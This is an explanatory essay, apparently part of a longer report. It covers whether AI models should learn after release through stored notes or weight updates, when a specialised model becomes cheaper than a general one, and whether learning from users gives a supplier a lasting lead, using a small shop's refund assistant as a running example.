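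Patel argues in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that some skills don't fit into notes. He imagines a student who tries a saxophone for the first time, writes down what she learned and leaves. The next beginner reads her notes, tries the instrument and adds to them. However many students take a turn, none will play well on the first attempt, because the skill has to build up in one brain.

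The analogy works for skills that a model lacks altogether. A refund assistant already writes good replies and only has to learn how this shop does things, so it is more like a trained saxophonist joining a new band. The January exception for wholesale buyers can be written down in one sentence, but judging which late refund will pay off is more like playing the saxophone, because even the staff can't fully explain how they do it.

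### Four reasons to keep learning

*Position* makes a more formal case for systems that never stop learning. It uses Abel and colleagues' (2023) definition, under which a problem calls for continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never stop learning. Checkers doesn't meet this definition, because a program that has provably solved it has nothing left to learn. But most deployed systems work in a world too complex for them to represent fully, and many still receive a reward signal after release, such as clicks or accepted suggestions. *Position* calls this "measurable deployment" and argues that a system in these conditions will perform worse if it stops learning than if it continues.

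It lists four ways in which a system's situation changes after release, all of which could affect the shop. The assistant's own actions change it, as when the assistant grants late refunds easily and customers learn to ask late. Outside events change it too, such as a postal strike that delays every parcel. Goals change when a new manager cares more about profit margins than customer loyalty. And some situations are new, as when the shop starts selling sofas, which customers can't return by post.

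Notes would handle several of these changes well. The new manager's priorities can take effect at the next lookup, whereas a model trained on six months of generous decisions would need many new examples to unlearn them. The postal strike needs a temporary note that someone deletes when the strike ends. The assistant's effect on customers' habits is harder to detect because it doesn't show in any single conversation. Someone has to compare refund rates over months, but they can then write down what they find.

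The paper therefore makes a better case for continued learning than for changing weights. It formally defines a learning rule as a mapping from everything a system has experienced to the policy it follows next, and a frozen model with a growing store of notes fits that definition. The paper accepts that learning from context can count in principle, but questions whether a finite context is enough to work out which earlier action caused a later result and to try out new approaches. These are real difficulties for the shop, where a refund in January may affect a sale in June.

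Its best commercial evidence, apart from Cursor Tab, comes from the ride-hailing company Lyft. In 2021, Lyft began matching drivers to passengers with an algorithm that kept updating its estimates from live results. Drivers completed millions more rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. Lyft tested the algorithm by alternating between it and the old one, which makes the result fairly convincing. But the algorithm updated numerical estimates of each match's value, using quick feedback on completed rides. Updating a language model could erase far more of what it has learned, and the feedback is much less clear.

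Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is more confident. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind a method called continual backprop. Shopify still retrains on old conversations to protect earlier skills.

### The case for leaving the weights alone

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the other side when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. Patel said that his video editors become much more useful over six months as they learn his taste and his audience's. Amodei replied that an AI with full use of a computer could study Patel's past interviews, the public's reactions and the history of edits, and ask Patel and his staff questions. He added that a new programmer may need six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read the code into its context and start work.

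Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code itself is a written memory, which few other jobs have. The objection only partly applies to the shop, because its old tickets contain thousands of decisions by experienced staff. A model that searched them would probably notice the January exception, but it would not find the reasons that people never typed, or what a manager said across the counter.

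Amodei describes learning in context as a somewhat weaker and more short-term version of how people learn on the job, and says a million tokens might correspond to days or weeks of human learning. He thinks that this, combined with the broad knowledge from training, may still be enough for most purposes. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said nothing in principle prevents a context of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. That seems low for a lifetime, since over 80 years it comes to 3,400 words a day, or about 23 minutes of talk. Someone who hears three hours of talk a day takes in nearly five million words in six months, or about 6.5 million tokens. That is several times the one or two million tokens that leading models typically take in, but well below the 100 million words Amodei described.

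Amodei thinks models are less accurate on very long contexts because they were trained on shorter texts, and he considers this an engineering problem. Patel sees it as a warning, and asks why practice on simulated office work would prepare a model to build a company if skills learned on short tasks don't carry over to long ones.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares notes and long contexts to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. On this view, a system doesn't have to learn as people do, as long as it does the job. Notes also have practical advantages, since the shop's manager can read them, correct a wrong one and keep them when the model is replaced.

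Stored notes are only as useful as the model's judgement about when to use them. In an example from *Prosaic Continual Learning*, Claude ignored a note about apples when it was irrelevant, while Kimi K2.5 always brought it up. The paper also reports that newer models use memory more successfully, so the same notes can become more useful without anyone editing them.

### A test with frozen weights

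The most direct evidence for memory comes from *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), which tested agents on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, with another language model playing the customer. An agent could search about 700 policy documents and had to make the right changes to a database. It went through the full set of tasks four times.

The agents' weights never changed. After each conversation, an agent wrote a short rule in the form "when this happens, do that" and saved it in a searchable store. In one version of the test, the agent found out only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The comparison agent could search the policy documents but had no memory of earlier attempts.

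| Agent | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 of 97 | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large, told only whether it succeeded | 10.3% | 16 | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large, given corrections | 17.0% | 32 | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large, reading Claude's notes | 28.9% | 51 | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 | 11.5% |
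| Claude Sonnet 5, given corrections | 39.7% | 62 | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reading Mistral's notes | 31.4% | 46 | 16.5% |

Corrections helped both models: Claude went from solving 26 tasks in the first round to 48 in the fourth, and Mistral went from nine to 23. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral never solved without memory, it solved 22 with corrections but only five when told only whether it had succeeded. For the shop, this suggests that a staff member's explanation of the right decision is far more useful than a customer's thumbs-down.

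The share of tasks that Mistral solved all four times didn't change, but this matters less than it seems, because an agent that fails a task, learns the rule and then succeeds three times in a row still counts as a failure on this measure. A more useful measure is how often a model that passed a task passed it again in the next round. Mistral did so 65% of the time with corrections, hardly better than its 61% with no memory. Claude improved more, from 70% with no memory to 83% with corrections.

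By the time an agent reached the last tasks in the first round, its store already held lessons from nearly all the others. If those lessons had helped with new tasks, the agents with memory should have done clearly better. But Mistral solved nine tasks with corrections and six without memory, and Claude solved 26 and 22, differences small enough to be chance. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task in the benchmark depends on its own rule. That is plausible, but it means the experiment shows agents getting better at situations they have already met, and gives little evidence about new ones.

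Tablan and colleagues argue that the agents weren't just storing answers, because the simulated customer behaves differently each time and because each model benefited from the other's notes. The second reason is weak, since a stored answer would also help any model that could read it. After a failure, the agent received the exact actions that would have worked and was then tested on the same task. This resembles a shop where the same kinds of dispute come up every week and a supervisor reviews every mistake. However, the feedback in the experiment was always correct, while real supervisors miss some mistakes and correct others wrongly.

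Even with corrections, Claude never solved 35 of the 97 tasks, and Mistral never solved 65. The experiment covers only one field, with a single run of each version. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

### Cost, new cases, mistakes and new models

Notes cost very little per request. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, ten rules of 60 tokens add $0.0006 to a conversation, or 12 cents a day for the whole shop. A million tokens of old tickets would add $1 to every conversation, or $200 a day, although suppliers often discount text they have recently processed.

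Storing lessons in the weights adds no text, but it can make the model expensive to run. A processor works efficiently when it applies the same weights to many requests at once. Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to make full use of the hardware, and that a single user with a private set of weights might need 100 times as much computing per request. The shop would rarely have more than a few conversations going at once. Cursor doesn't have this problem with Composer because all its users share the same weights. Small LoRA-type add-on weights are a compromise, since many customers can share the same base model. Engram, a startup featured in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, trains such add-ons for individual teams.

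Changing the weights probably works better than memory for new cases, though the evidence is thin. In Microsoft Research's box-pushing game, a small model did about three points better with its written lessons trained into the weights than with them in the prompt. Inc. Russia reports that Georgia Tech's method for training models on invented events did especially well against rival methods on questions that required linking several events and working out their consequences. With Gemma 3, it reached 79.07% accuracy, against 53.73% for another method. Lookup still worked better for exact figures, so the researchers favour combining it with training. For the shop, the supplier could keep the January exception as a note and train the judgement about good customers into the weights, if there are enough examples. Six months at one small shop may not produce enough, because most refund requests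 are routine.

A note is much easier to correct than a lesson in the weights, but deleting it isn't always enough. The store used by Tablan and colleagues merges similar notes and derives new ones from groups of old ones. If a mistaken rule has fed into three other notes, someone has to find those too. But the shop can at least search its notes for a mistake, which nobody can do reliably with weights. Notes can also affect a model's safety, even when each one looks harmless.

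Notes also have a clear advantage when the base model changes. With Claude's notes, Mistral succeeded in 28.9% of attempts, compared with 23.7% in its own best round with corrections. That was also slightly better than Claude did without memory, though the difference could be chance. Claude gained less from Mistral's notes, mainly because Mistral had solved few tasks that Claude couldn't. But Tablan and colleagues cite other work in which one model's memory made another perform worse than it did with none.

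A weight adjustment, by contrast, works only with the model it was trained on. When a better base model comes out, the supplier has to repeat the training, which it can do only if it has kept the conversations or corrections. Even a supplier that trains weights would therefore be wise to keep a readable record of the lessons.

Some designs fall between the two. Transformer describes Google's Titans, in which the main model stays frozen while a small memory network beside it adjusts its own weights whenever something surprising happens. According to Search Engine Journal, Google's "sleep" method puts new knowledge into spare parts of the network instead of writing over old knowledge. When researchers used it to teach a model several unfamiliar languages in turn, the model lost almost none of its ability in the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning caused forgetting. If this works at the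 scale of a commercial model, the risk of forgetting will be a weaker reason to prefer notes. But the shop still couldn't read what the model had learned or move it to another supplier's model.

### The forecasts

In the 30 July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei said there was perhaps some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". He compared it to reasoning, which had looked like a fundamental obstacle until reinforcement learning largely solved it. He gave no date for a solution, and said AI would have enormous economic effects even if nobody ever found one.

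By February 2026 he was more specific, telling Patel there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two. Asked when an AI would be as good as a human video editor with six months in the job, he guessed one to three years and called it a hunch, with odds of about 50/50. The earliest of these dates is still two months away, so it is too soon to judge his predictions.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, gave an earlier date, predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) traces the remark to the No Priors podcast. With less than four weeks of the year left, the prediction looks wrong if he meant a general assistant that learns a job as a person does. The leading laboratories' main assistants still appear to run on frozen weights, and in August Dwarkesh Podcast was still discussing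 continual learning as a future development. He has a better case if longer contexts and better notes count as "satisfying", but he didn't define the word.

Patel's own forecast has held up better so far. In a December 2025 essay quoted by Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that continual learning would improve gradually, as in-context learning had since GPT-3, rather than be solved all at once. In 2026, notes and revised instructions spread before weight changes did, which fits that pattern. Gradient Flow expects regular weight updates to catch on first where there is a lot of valuable work and clear feedback, conditions that fit Cursor much better than the shop.

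## When is a specialised model cheaper than a general one?

A supplier that trains its own model usually pays less per request than it would for a general model. But it also has to pay for its own engineers, training data and hardware, while customers of OpenAI or Google don't. Some companies have reported very large savings, but most of their figures leave out these extra costs.

### The break-even condition

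Let *N* be the number of requests a year, *s* the saving on each request, *v* the value per request of any gain in quality, and *F* the yearly fixed cost of data, annotators, engineers, training, testing and reserved hardware. A specialised model pays for itself when

*N* × (*s* + *v*) > *F*

Suppose the shop's refund assistant reads 5,000 tokens of instructions, policy and messages in each conversation and writes 1,000 tokens, including its reasoning. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* gives the price of that general model, released in November 2026, as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Each conversation then costs 3 cents, half for reading and half for writing. If a specialised model costs a fifth as much to run, or 0.6 cents, *s* is 2.4 cents.

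*F* comes to $1.2 million a year if we assume three engineers at $250,000 each, $100,000 each for data, training and testing, and $150,000 for hardware on standby. These figures are guesses, and a frugal team could spend less. The table below leaves out quality for now (*v* = 0) and compares the shop, which has 200 conversations a day, with a large platform that has 100 million a year.

| Conversations a year | Price of the general model | Saving per conversation | Total saving | Result after fixed costs |
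|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73,000 | Today's | 2.4 cents | $1,752 | Loss of about $1.2 million |
| 100 million | Today's | 2.4 cents | $2.4 million | Gain of $1.2 million |
| 73,000 | Halved | 0.9 cents | $657 | Loss of about $1.2 million |
| 100 million | Halved | 0.9 cents | $900,000 | Loss of $300,000 |

At the general model's current price, the break-even point is 50 million conversations a year, or about 137,000 a day. If that price halves, the saving per conversation falls by more than half, because the specialised model still costs the same to run. The break-even point rises to 133 million conversations a year, and the platform loses money instead of gaining it. If better chips or a better base model also halved the specialised model's running cost, the platform would exactly break even.

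The shop would never come close to breaking even on a specialised model. It spends about $2,200 a year on the general model, so even a specialised model that cost nothing to run would save it less in a year than one of these engineers earns in a week.

Quality can matter more than running costs. Suppose each conversation the assistant fails to resolve takes $5 of staff time. A specialised model that resolves two more conversations in every 100 then saves the shop an extra 10 cents per conversation, four times the saving on computing. This lowers the break-even point to just under 10 million, and halving the general model's price would raise it only to 11 million. But a specialised model that resolves one fewer conversation in every 200 costs the shop 2.5 cents per conversation, which cancels the saving on computing. A difference that small is hard to detect without a large test.

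### Shopify's $27 million

Shopify has published the largest saving, for an agent that answers merchants' questions and is retrained daily. Shopify estimates that a general model could easily cost $27 million a year at its traffic, and that its own model could cost closer to $1 million, or 96% less. The agent serves up to 2,000 requests a minute. At that rate around the clock, it would answer 1.05 billion requests a year, at about 2.6 cents each on the general model and 0.1 cents on Shopify's own. Average traffic must be lower than the peak, so the real cost per request is probably higher for both models.

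Both figures are Shopify's own estimates, and they cover only the cost of running the models. They leave out the cost of the general models that repair failed conversations, the outside annotators and the daily training. But the estimated saving is $26 million, so even if Shopify's fixed costs were $5 million a year, the general model's price would have to fall by 78% before it became cheaper than the specialised one.

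A shorter prompt accounts for part of the saving. The agent's standing instructions were about 6,000 tokens long, and the model had to take them into account for every token it wrote. Shopify replaced them with about 1,500 "gist tokens". An ordinary token enters the network as a list of numbers that stands for a piece of text. A gist token is also a list of numbers, but it doesn't have to match any piece of text, so it can carry more information. To set these numbers, Shopify ran the same model with the full instructions and with the gist tokens, then adjusted the gist tokens, but not the model's weights, until both versions gave similar probabilities for the next token. Shopify's automatic judge detected no loss of quality.

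In a load test at 350 requests a minute, the wait for the first token fell by about 19% and the total time by about 38%. The same processors handled about 16% more requests per second, so the same traffic needed roughly 14% fewer processors. That reduction accounts for only a small part of a 96% saving, most of which must come from the cheaper model itself.

A customer of a closed general model can't compress a prompt this way, because compression requires access to the model's internals. Providers instead offer a discount on input their systems have cached. Google's discount is 95%, which cuts the cost of a 6,000-token prompt on Gemini 4 Neon from 1.8 cents to 0.09 cents. That saving of 1.71 cents would be large for a request costing 2.6 cents. Shopify doesn't name the general model in its comparison or say how it treated such discounts, so its $27 million figure could be well above what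 a careful buyer would pay.

### Intercom's two kinds of model

Fin, a customer-service software company formerly called Intercom, has used specialised models both for small steps in its process and for writing the answers. It renamed itself after its AI agent in May 2026, and Salesforce has since agreed to buy it, as ITPro's *Salesforce buys Fin for $3.6bn* reports.

One of the small steps rewrites a customer's question into a standard form before the system searches for an answer. Fergal Reid, Intercom's AI chief, recalled in the interview *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen* (Bronsdon, 2026) that this step "could have been like a quarter million dollars a month" on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Intercom replaced GPT-4.1 with a fine-tuned Qwen model of 14 billion weights and, by his account, saved almost all of that. The saving, nearly $3 million a year, would be more than twice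 the fixed costs assumed above.

However, Fin says that what appears to be the same model cuts costs by only 12.5% compared with leading general models. That figure may cover the agent's total bill rather than this one step, but the company doesn't say. Also, Reid gave his figure from memory.

The answering model, Apex 1.0, is more ambitious. VentureBeat reports that it resolved 73.1% of customers' issues without human help, against 71.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, at about a fifth of the cost of using such models directly. It answered in 3.7 seconds, 0.6 seconds faster than the next-fastest model. Intercom ran these benchmarks itself. Apex's speed may have lowered its resolution rate, since Reid says that slower replies raise resolution rates in live use, perhaps because customers think the bot has done more work.

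Whether these gains pay for the team that built the model depends on how much Intercom would otherwise spend on a general one. Fin resolves about two million queries a week. At a resolution rate of 71.1%, that implies 2.8 million conversations, so two more percentage points would add about 56,000 resolutions a week. Intercom charges $0.99 for each, which makes the quality gain worth $2.9 million a year. Its AI group had grown from about six people to 60 in three years, and 60 people at $250,000 each would cost $15 million a year. For cheaper computing to cover the other $12 million or so, Intercom's bill for a general answering model would have to be at least $15 million a year, or about 10 cents per conversation.

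Intercom hasn't published that bill, but it is plausible given what Reid remembers paying for one small step. The calculation is also too strict, because the same people build Fin's other models, many of which Intercom would need even if it had kept a general model for the answers.

More recently, Fin reported that Apex 2.0 produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0, and that a related model for multi-step procedures produces 15% more than Claude Sonnet 5, the best general model Fin tested for that work. Fin doesn't give running costs for Apex 2.0 or the procedures model, and it doesn't compare Apex 2.0 directly with a general model.

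### Composer 2.5's price per task

Artificial Analysis (2026), an outside testing company, measured a cost of $0.44 per coding task for Cursor's Composer 2.5 and $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting. The $0.44 is for the fast variant, which is Cursor's default. The standard variant costs roughly a sixth as much, or about 7 cents, but takes 9.3 minutes per task instead of 6.7. Composer 2.5 performed slightly worse on the index of coding tasks behind these figures, scoring 63 against 65 for GPT-5.5 and 67 for Opus 4.7, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

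Cursor publishes its own test, which covers more models and settings. These are some of the results from July 2026:

| Model and setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, max | 72.9% | $18.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 64.8% | $11.02 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 64.3% | $4.37 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.7% | $1.92 |
| Composer 2 | 52.2% | $0.56 |
| GPT-5.5, low | 48.8% | $1.19 |
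| Kimi K2.5, the base of both Composers | 31.9% | $0.87 |

GPT-5.5 at its extra-high setting is the cheapest general model that scores at least as well as Composer 2.5, and it costs eight times as much. At its lowest setting, GPT-5.5 still costs twice as much as Composer 2.5 and scores 14 points less. Fable 5 has the highest score, almost ten points above Composer 2.5, but costs 33 times as much. Cursor drew the test tasks from sessions in its own product and trained Composer to work in that product, which probably helps Composer's score.

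These figures are all prices, which may differ from what the companies spend. Cursor calculates the cost per task from published token prices, and it sets Composer's price itself. A programmer who pays $0.55 instead of $4.37 saves the difference, but Cursor also has to recover the cost of training. Cursor told Artificial Analysis that its own further training made up about 85% of the computing used to train Composer 2.5, or nearly six times as much as the base model had needed.

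### The case for small models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, proposes that agents use small models by default and call a large one only when the work requires general reasoning or open conversation. An agent breaks a large task into many calls to a language model, and most of these are narrow and repetitive, such as working out what a user wants or filling in the fields of a database query. Code reads the output, so the model has to get one format right every time and rarely needs its wider knowledge. The researchers argue that a small model fine-tuned for such a call will do it well enough.

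The paper defines a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant fewer than about ten billion weights. According to its estimates, running a model with seven billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning the small model, according to the paper, takes only a few hours on a graphics processor and usually needs no more than 10,000 to 100,000 examples. An agent's own logs can supply these examples once the company has removed personal data.

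The 10-to-30-fold range largely follows from the models' sizes. If a model uses all its weights for every token, the amount of arithmetic grows in proportion to the number of weights, so models with 70 billion and 175 billion weights do 10 and 25 times as much as one with seven billion. But many large models now use only some of their weights for each token, a design known as mixture of experts. Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion per token, so it does only about 4.6 times as much arithmetic as a seven-billion-weight model. It still needs enough memory for all its weights, but a provider with heavy traffic can spread the cost of that memory over many customers.

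The saving also depends on the small model doing the job as well as a large one would. The paper cites many benchmarks on which small models matched much larger ones, and argues that fine-tuning can make a small model reliable enough for a narrow task. Intercom's 14-billion-weight model for rewriting questions supports this, though it is slightly too big for the paper's definition of a small model. For whole tasks, the evidence favours large models. Companies that wanted a specialised model to handle whole conversations or programming jobs chose large base models. Apex 1.0 has hundreds of billions of weights, and Composer 2.5 is larger still.

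The researchers accept that a specialised model's processors are harder to keep busy than a general model's, and that published comparisons often omit the cost of setting up the system and employing people to maintain it. They say it is not yet clear whether these costs cancel the saving, though they expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to help.

A small specialised model would cost the shop more than a general one because the shop would be paying for idle hardware. Suppose it rents one processor for $3 an hour to run a small refund model. That costs $72 a day, or 36 cents for each of its 200 daily conversations, which is 12 times the price of Gemini 4 Neon. The shop would need 2,400 conversations a day to match the general model's price, before paying anyone to train or check the small one. More generally, a model that is ten times cheaper when its processors are fully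 busy loses that advantage if its processors are busy only a tenth as much as the general model's.

### Cheaper general models

A company deciding whether to train its own model should compare it with the cheapest alternative that does the job, and there are more cheap alternatives now than a year ago. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, describes leading AI companies shifting from competing over the best model to competing over cost. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than the previous version, according to Inc. Russia. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while Meta's Muse Spark cost $1.25 and $4.25. Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta’s Muse* calls cheaper models good enough for many uses, and cites Ramp figures showing that the most advanced models' share of AI spending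 fell from 53% to 45% during August.

Some buyers can already get the halved price in the break-even table. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen costs $1.50 and $7.50 per million tokens, exactly half as much as Neon, according to a Google slide reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. It scores 54 on Artificial Analysis's general index, compared with 61 for Neon. If Hydrogen handles refunds as well as Neon does, the platform with 100 million conversations would lose money by training its own model. In Business Standard's *Enterprises face a reckoning in their AI costs*, a Google Cloud executive, whose company has an obvious interest in selling its own models, likewise says that most customers don't need Google's Pro model because the cheaper Flash is so capable. But the same article cites experts who expect tenfold savings from small models trained on a company's own data.

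Token prices can exaggerate the fall, though. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) describes a model that performs close to Claude Opus 4.8 at a lower price per token. On Cursor's test, however, Sonnet 5 at its maximum setting cost $6.87 a task and scored 61.2%, while Opus 4.8 at its extra-high setting cost $6.14 and scored 62.1%. Sonnet 5 needed many more tokens per task. Google says Gemini 4 Neon costs 32% less per task than the larger Gemini 4 Carbon at the default setting, but Artificial Analysis puts the saving at about 17%, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Some prices have also risen, including that of Google's cheap Flash tier, which went up with its 2026 update, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*.

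Improving a model's instructions is another alternative to training it. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, December 2026) reports an experiment on a banking benchmark. Without changing any weights, Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model's weaknesses and, in one setup, sent difficult cases to a larger model. In the refund example, 7% of the general model's cost would be 0.2 cents per conversation, less than the 0.6 cents assumed for the specialised model. At that cost, training would be worthwhile only if it produced better answers. Nambiar's costs exclude developers' time. His method, like training, needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones.

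A company can also use an open-weight model as it is. In The Indian Express' *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*, the head of a company that sells access to such models says some Chinese ones cost as little as 20% of the price of the leading general models and are 80–90% as powerful. Intercom reports the same saving, about four-fifths, for Apex. If that seller is right, the low running cost of a specialised model may come mostly from its open base, which anyone can use without further training. The training improves quality. In Cursor's test, it raised the base model's score from 31.9% to 63.2%.

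### When the base model is replaced

New base models shorten the useful life of a specialised one. Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026. By July, Moonshot's newer Kimi K2.7 Code scored slightly higher on Cursor's own test without any training by Cursor, though Composer 2 was still much cheaper, at $0.56 a task against $1.92. Composer 2.5 then scored 11 points more than Composer 2 on the same base, which shows that a company can also get ahead by training its existing base model further instead of switching to a new one.

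Either way, the company has to keep paying. In the example above, training and testing cost $200,000 a year. If the company repeated both for a new base model every four months, the yearly cost would rise to $600,000, and the break-even point would rise from 50 million conversations to about 67 million. Intercom told VentureBeat that it plans to change base models over time, and Apex 2.0 already uses a stronger one. Cursor has begun training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI and says this uses ten times as much computing in total.

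Intercom argues against simply waiting for the next general model. In Fin's *General intelligence isn’t the bottleneck*, it reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5 did no better than the older Sonnet 4.0 at answering customers' questions from retrieved documents. Reid's explanation is that, for some tasks, more intelligence makes little difference beyond a certain point. He compares the choice to hiring for a clothes shop, where 20 years in retail are worth more than a Nobel Prize in physics.

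This may be overstated. Fin had been running on Sonnet 4.0, and if Intercom wrote its instructions around that model, newer models may have failed because they needed different instructions. Nambiar's experiment starts from this problem. Intercom also credits a stronger base model for part of Apex 2.0's improvement, which suggests that general ability still matters. Even if Reid is right that customer service doesn't need the most intelligent model, that favours cheap general models as much as specialised ones, because a buyer can choose a general model like Hydrogen and skip the training.

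Falling general-model prices have already rescued Intercom from selling at a loss. When it began charging $0.99 per resolution, each one cost about $1.50 on GPT-4, so it lost about 51 cents on each. Reid was betting that computing would get cheaper and that the agent would resolve more cases. The product's answers came from general models until Apex 1.0 was released, by which time it was approaching $100 million in yearly revenue.

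### Which work and which firms

Work is most likely to pass the test if it is frequent, narrow and easy to grade, and stays much the same for at least a year. Shopify's database questions, code completion, and sorting or summarising documents all fit this description well. Unusual or varied work, such as the shop's decisions about late refunds for good customers, rarely passes because the company can't collect enough examples and a mistake may cost far more than the computing. Many companies will have both kinds of work and should use both kinds of model. Intercom remained a heavy customer of Anthropic after launching Apex, according to Fin's *The age of vertical models is here*.

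With the fixed costs assumed above and an 80% saving, a specialised model is cheaper for a company with its own training team only if the company would otherwise spend more than $1.5 million a year on a general model for one kind of work. AT&T easily reaches that scale. Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026) reports that AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day and fine-tunes open models on its own data. At that volume, each dollar in the average price of a million tokens adds about $16 million a year to its bill. In the article carried by The Indian Express, AT&T's data chief says the company was saving up to 80% on AI costs. But open models handled only 40% of its AI use at the time, so 80% is probably the saving on the work it moved rather than on the whole bill. Some of that saving must also come from switching to open models, rather than from fine-tuning them.

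Chenyu Zhao, a co-founder of Fireworks, puts the threshold much lower. According to Inc. Russia, he thinks adapting a cheaper model becomes worthwhile at 10,000 to 100,000 users, when a company's monthly AI bill may reach $10,000 to $100,000. At the bottom of that range, an 80% saving is worth $96,000 a year, less than half the cost of one engineer in the example. At the top, it is worth $960,000, still less than the assumed fixed costs.

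Zhao's figures make more sense for a company that pays a service to handle the whole process. Fireworks sells fine-tuning and hosting, so he has a reason to give a low threshold, but such services remove some of the largest fixed costs. They already employ the specialists, and they can keep processors busy by serving many customers from one base model with small add-on weights. Suppose a customer needs a fifth of an engineer's time and $25,000 a year for examples and testing. Its fixed costs are then $75,000 a year, and it breaks even at about 3.1 million conversations a year, or a general-model bill of roughly $7,800 a month. That is close to the bottom of Zhao's range. The estimate assumes that the service passes on its low running cost instead of keeping the savings as profit.

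Renting also means trusting the service with customers' data. Fireworks disclosed two security incidents in autumn 2026 in which attackers reached some customers' data. Uber and Notion were among the customers affected.

The shop is too small even for fine-tuning. One run might cost it less than $100 in computing, but collecting the minimum of 10,000 conversations would take 50 days. If an employee paid $30 an hour then spent two minutes checking each conversation, the checking would cost $10,000, which is more than four years of general-model bills.

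Small firms can still use a specialised model if a supplier trains one for all of them. A thousand shops of this size have 73 million conversations a year, enough to pass the break-even point at today's prices, though not if the general model's price halves. Shopify and Intercom are suppliers of this kind, so whether a specialised model saves them money depends on the total traffic from all their customers. Those customers don't necessarily pay less. Intercom still charged $0.99 per resolution when it introduced Apex, so at first it kept the saving on computing. At a resolution rate of 73%, Fin would cost one of these shops about $145 a day, compared with $6 for Neon's tokens, but the shop would get a finished product and pay only for resolved cases.

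Firms can now rent Apex through a developer interface to build their own products on it, as Intercom announced in *Never stop disrupting yourself; introducing the Fin API platform*. Contracts start at $250,000 a year, more than a hundred times what the shop would spend on a general model.

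## Does learning from use give a supplier a lasting lead?

A specialised model can save its owner money without protecting the owner from competitors, because a rival can download and train the same open-weight base. The rival would still lack the leader's records of how customers reacted. The usual claim is that more users produce more of these records, which improve the product, and the better product attracts still more users, until nobody can catch up.

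For this to happen, extra use has to improve the product by a worthwhile amount, and enough customers have to switch because of it. If either effect is weak, the cycle slows or stops.

### How the circle differs from experience in a factory

Economists have long studied a similar advantage in manufacturing, called learning by doing. A factory that has built a thousand engines can usually build the next one more cheaply than a newcomer can, so it can cut its price and win more orders. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models the case where experience makes a product better instead of cheaper to make. The leading firm can then raise its price over time, because customers will pay more for the improved product.

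Software suppliers can also learn in ways that factories can't. Google Maps pools data from all its drivers to predict traffic, which is across-user learning. Google's Nest thermostat adapts to one household's preferences, which is within-user learning. A supplier can improve an online product while customers are using it, which a manufacturer can't do with an engine that has left the factory.

The circle also differs from the advantage of a telephone network because a trained model keeps what it learned from customers who have left, whereas the network's value depends on its current users.

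### A tenfold lead on a learning curve

In Hagiu and Wright's model, an incumbent *I* and an entrant *E* compete on price, period after period. A firm's product is worth *s* + *f*(*N*) to each customer, where *s* is its value without any learning, *N* is the number of periods in which the firm has served the market, and *f* is a learning curve that rises and then goes flat. All customers are alike, so the firm with the better offer gets all of them. Written compactly, the entrant wins if

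*s*_E − *s*_I ≥ Δ, where Δ = (1 − δ) Σ δʲ [*f*_I(*N*_I + *j*) − *f*_E(*N*_E + *j*)]

The sum runs over all future periods *j* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and δ is the value today of a dollar next period. The formula compares a future in which the incumbent serves everyone with one in which the entrant does. Δ is the average difference in what learning adds to the product, with later periods counting for less. The entrant's product must be better by at least Δ in some other way.

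Suppose 10,000 customers hold a million conversations a quarter with an AI assistant. Each million conversations that a supplier learns from makes its assistant worth $10 more per quarter to every customer. Learning stops at ten million conversations, when the gain reaches $100. Two suppliers improve at this same rate and have the same limit, but the leader has ten times as much data as the other.

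| Leader's conversations | Follower's conversations | Value added by learning, leader | Value added by learning, follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | $10 | $1 | $9 |
| 10 million | 1 million | $100 | $10 | $90 |
| 50 million | 5 million | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| 100 million | 10 million | $100 | $100 | $0 |

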